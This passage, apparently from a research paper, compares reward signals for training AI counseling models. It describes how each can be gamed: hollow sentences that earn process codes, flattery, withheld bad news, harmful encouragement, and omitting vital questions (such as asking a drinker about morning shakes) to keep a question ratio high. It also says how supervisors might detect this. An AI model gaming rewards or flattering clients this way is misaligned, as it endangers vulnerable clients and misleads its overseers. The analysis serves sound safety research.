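| Process codes | Sentences that earn a code without helping; faults that no code covers | A supervisor reading transcripts, if the fault lies in what the counselor said |
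| Client feelings or approval | Flattery, missing bad news, harmful encouragement of those who welcome it | A clinician or relative who sees the consequences; rarely the client, who is satisfied |
| Mixed rewards | Errors that all the scorers share; faults that none of them scores | A human rater, or a judge with different weaknesses, outside the training |

A simulated client who holds back belongs between the first two rows. The reward depends on the client's progress, but a model's labels for what both speakers say determine that progress.

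The clearest advantage of process codes is that gaming them is visible. A supervisor can see repeated openers and guessed feelings in a transcript without knowing how the client's life turned out. These flaws also tend to appear with every client, so a small sample of transcripts is informative. The harm is likely to be milder too. A client who hears too many reflections may be bored or leave, whereas the models in Williams and colleagues' study encouraged gameable users to harm themselves or others.

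This advantage disappears when the policy games the reward by leaving something out. A policy that avoids questions to keep its R:Q high may never ask the drinker whether his hands shake in the morning. He is unlikely to notice the omission, and the transcript may read well. A supervisor would catch it only by checking the conversation against a list of questions the counselor should have asked.
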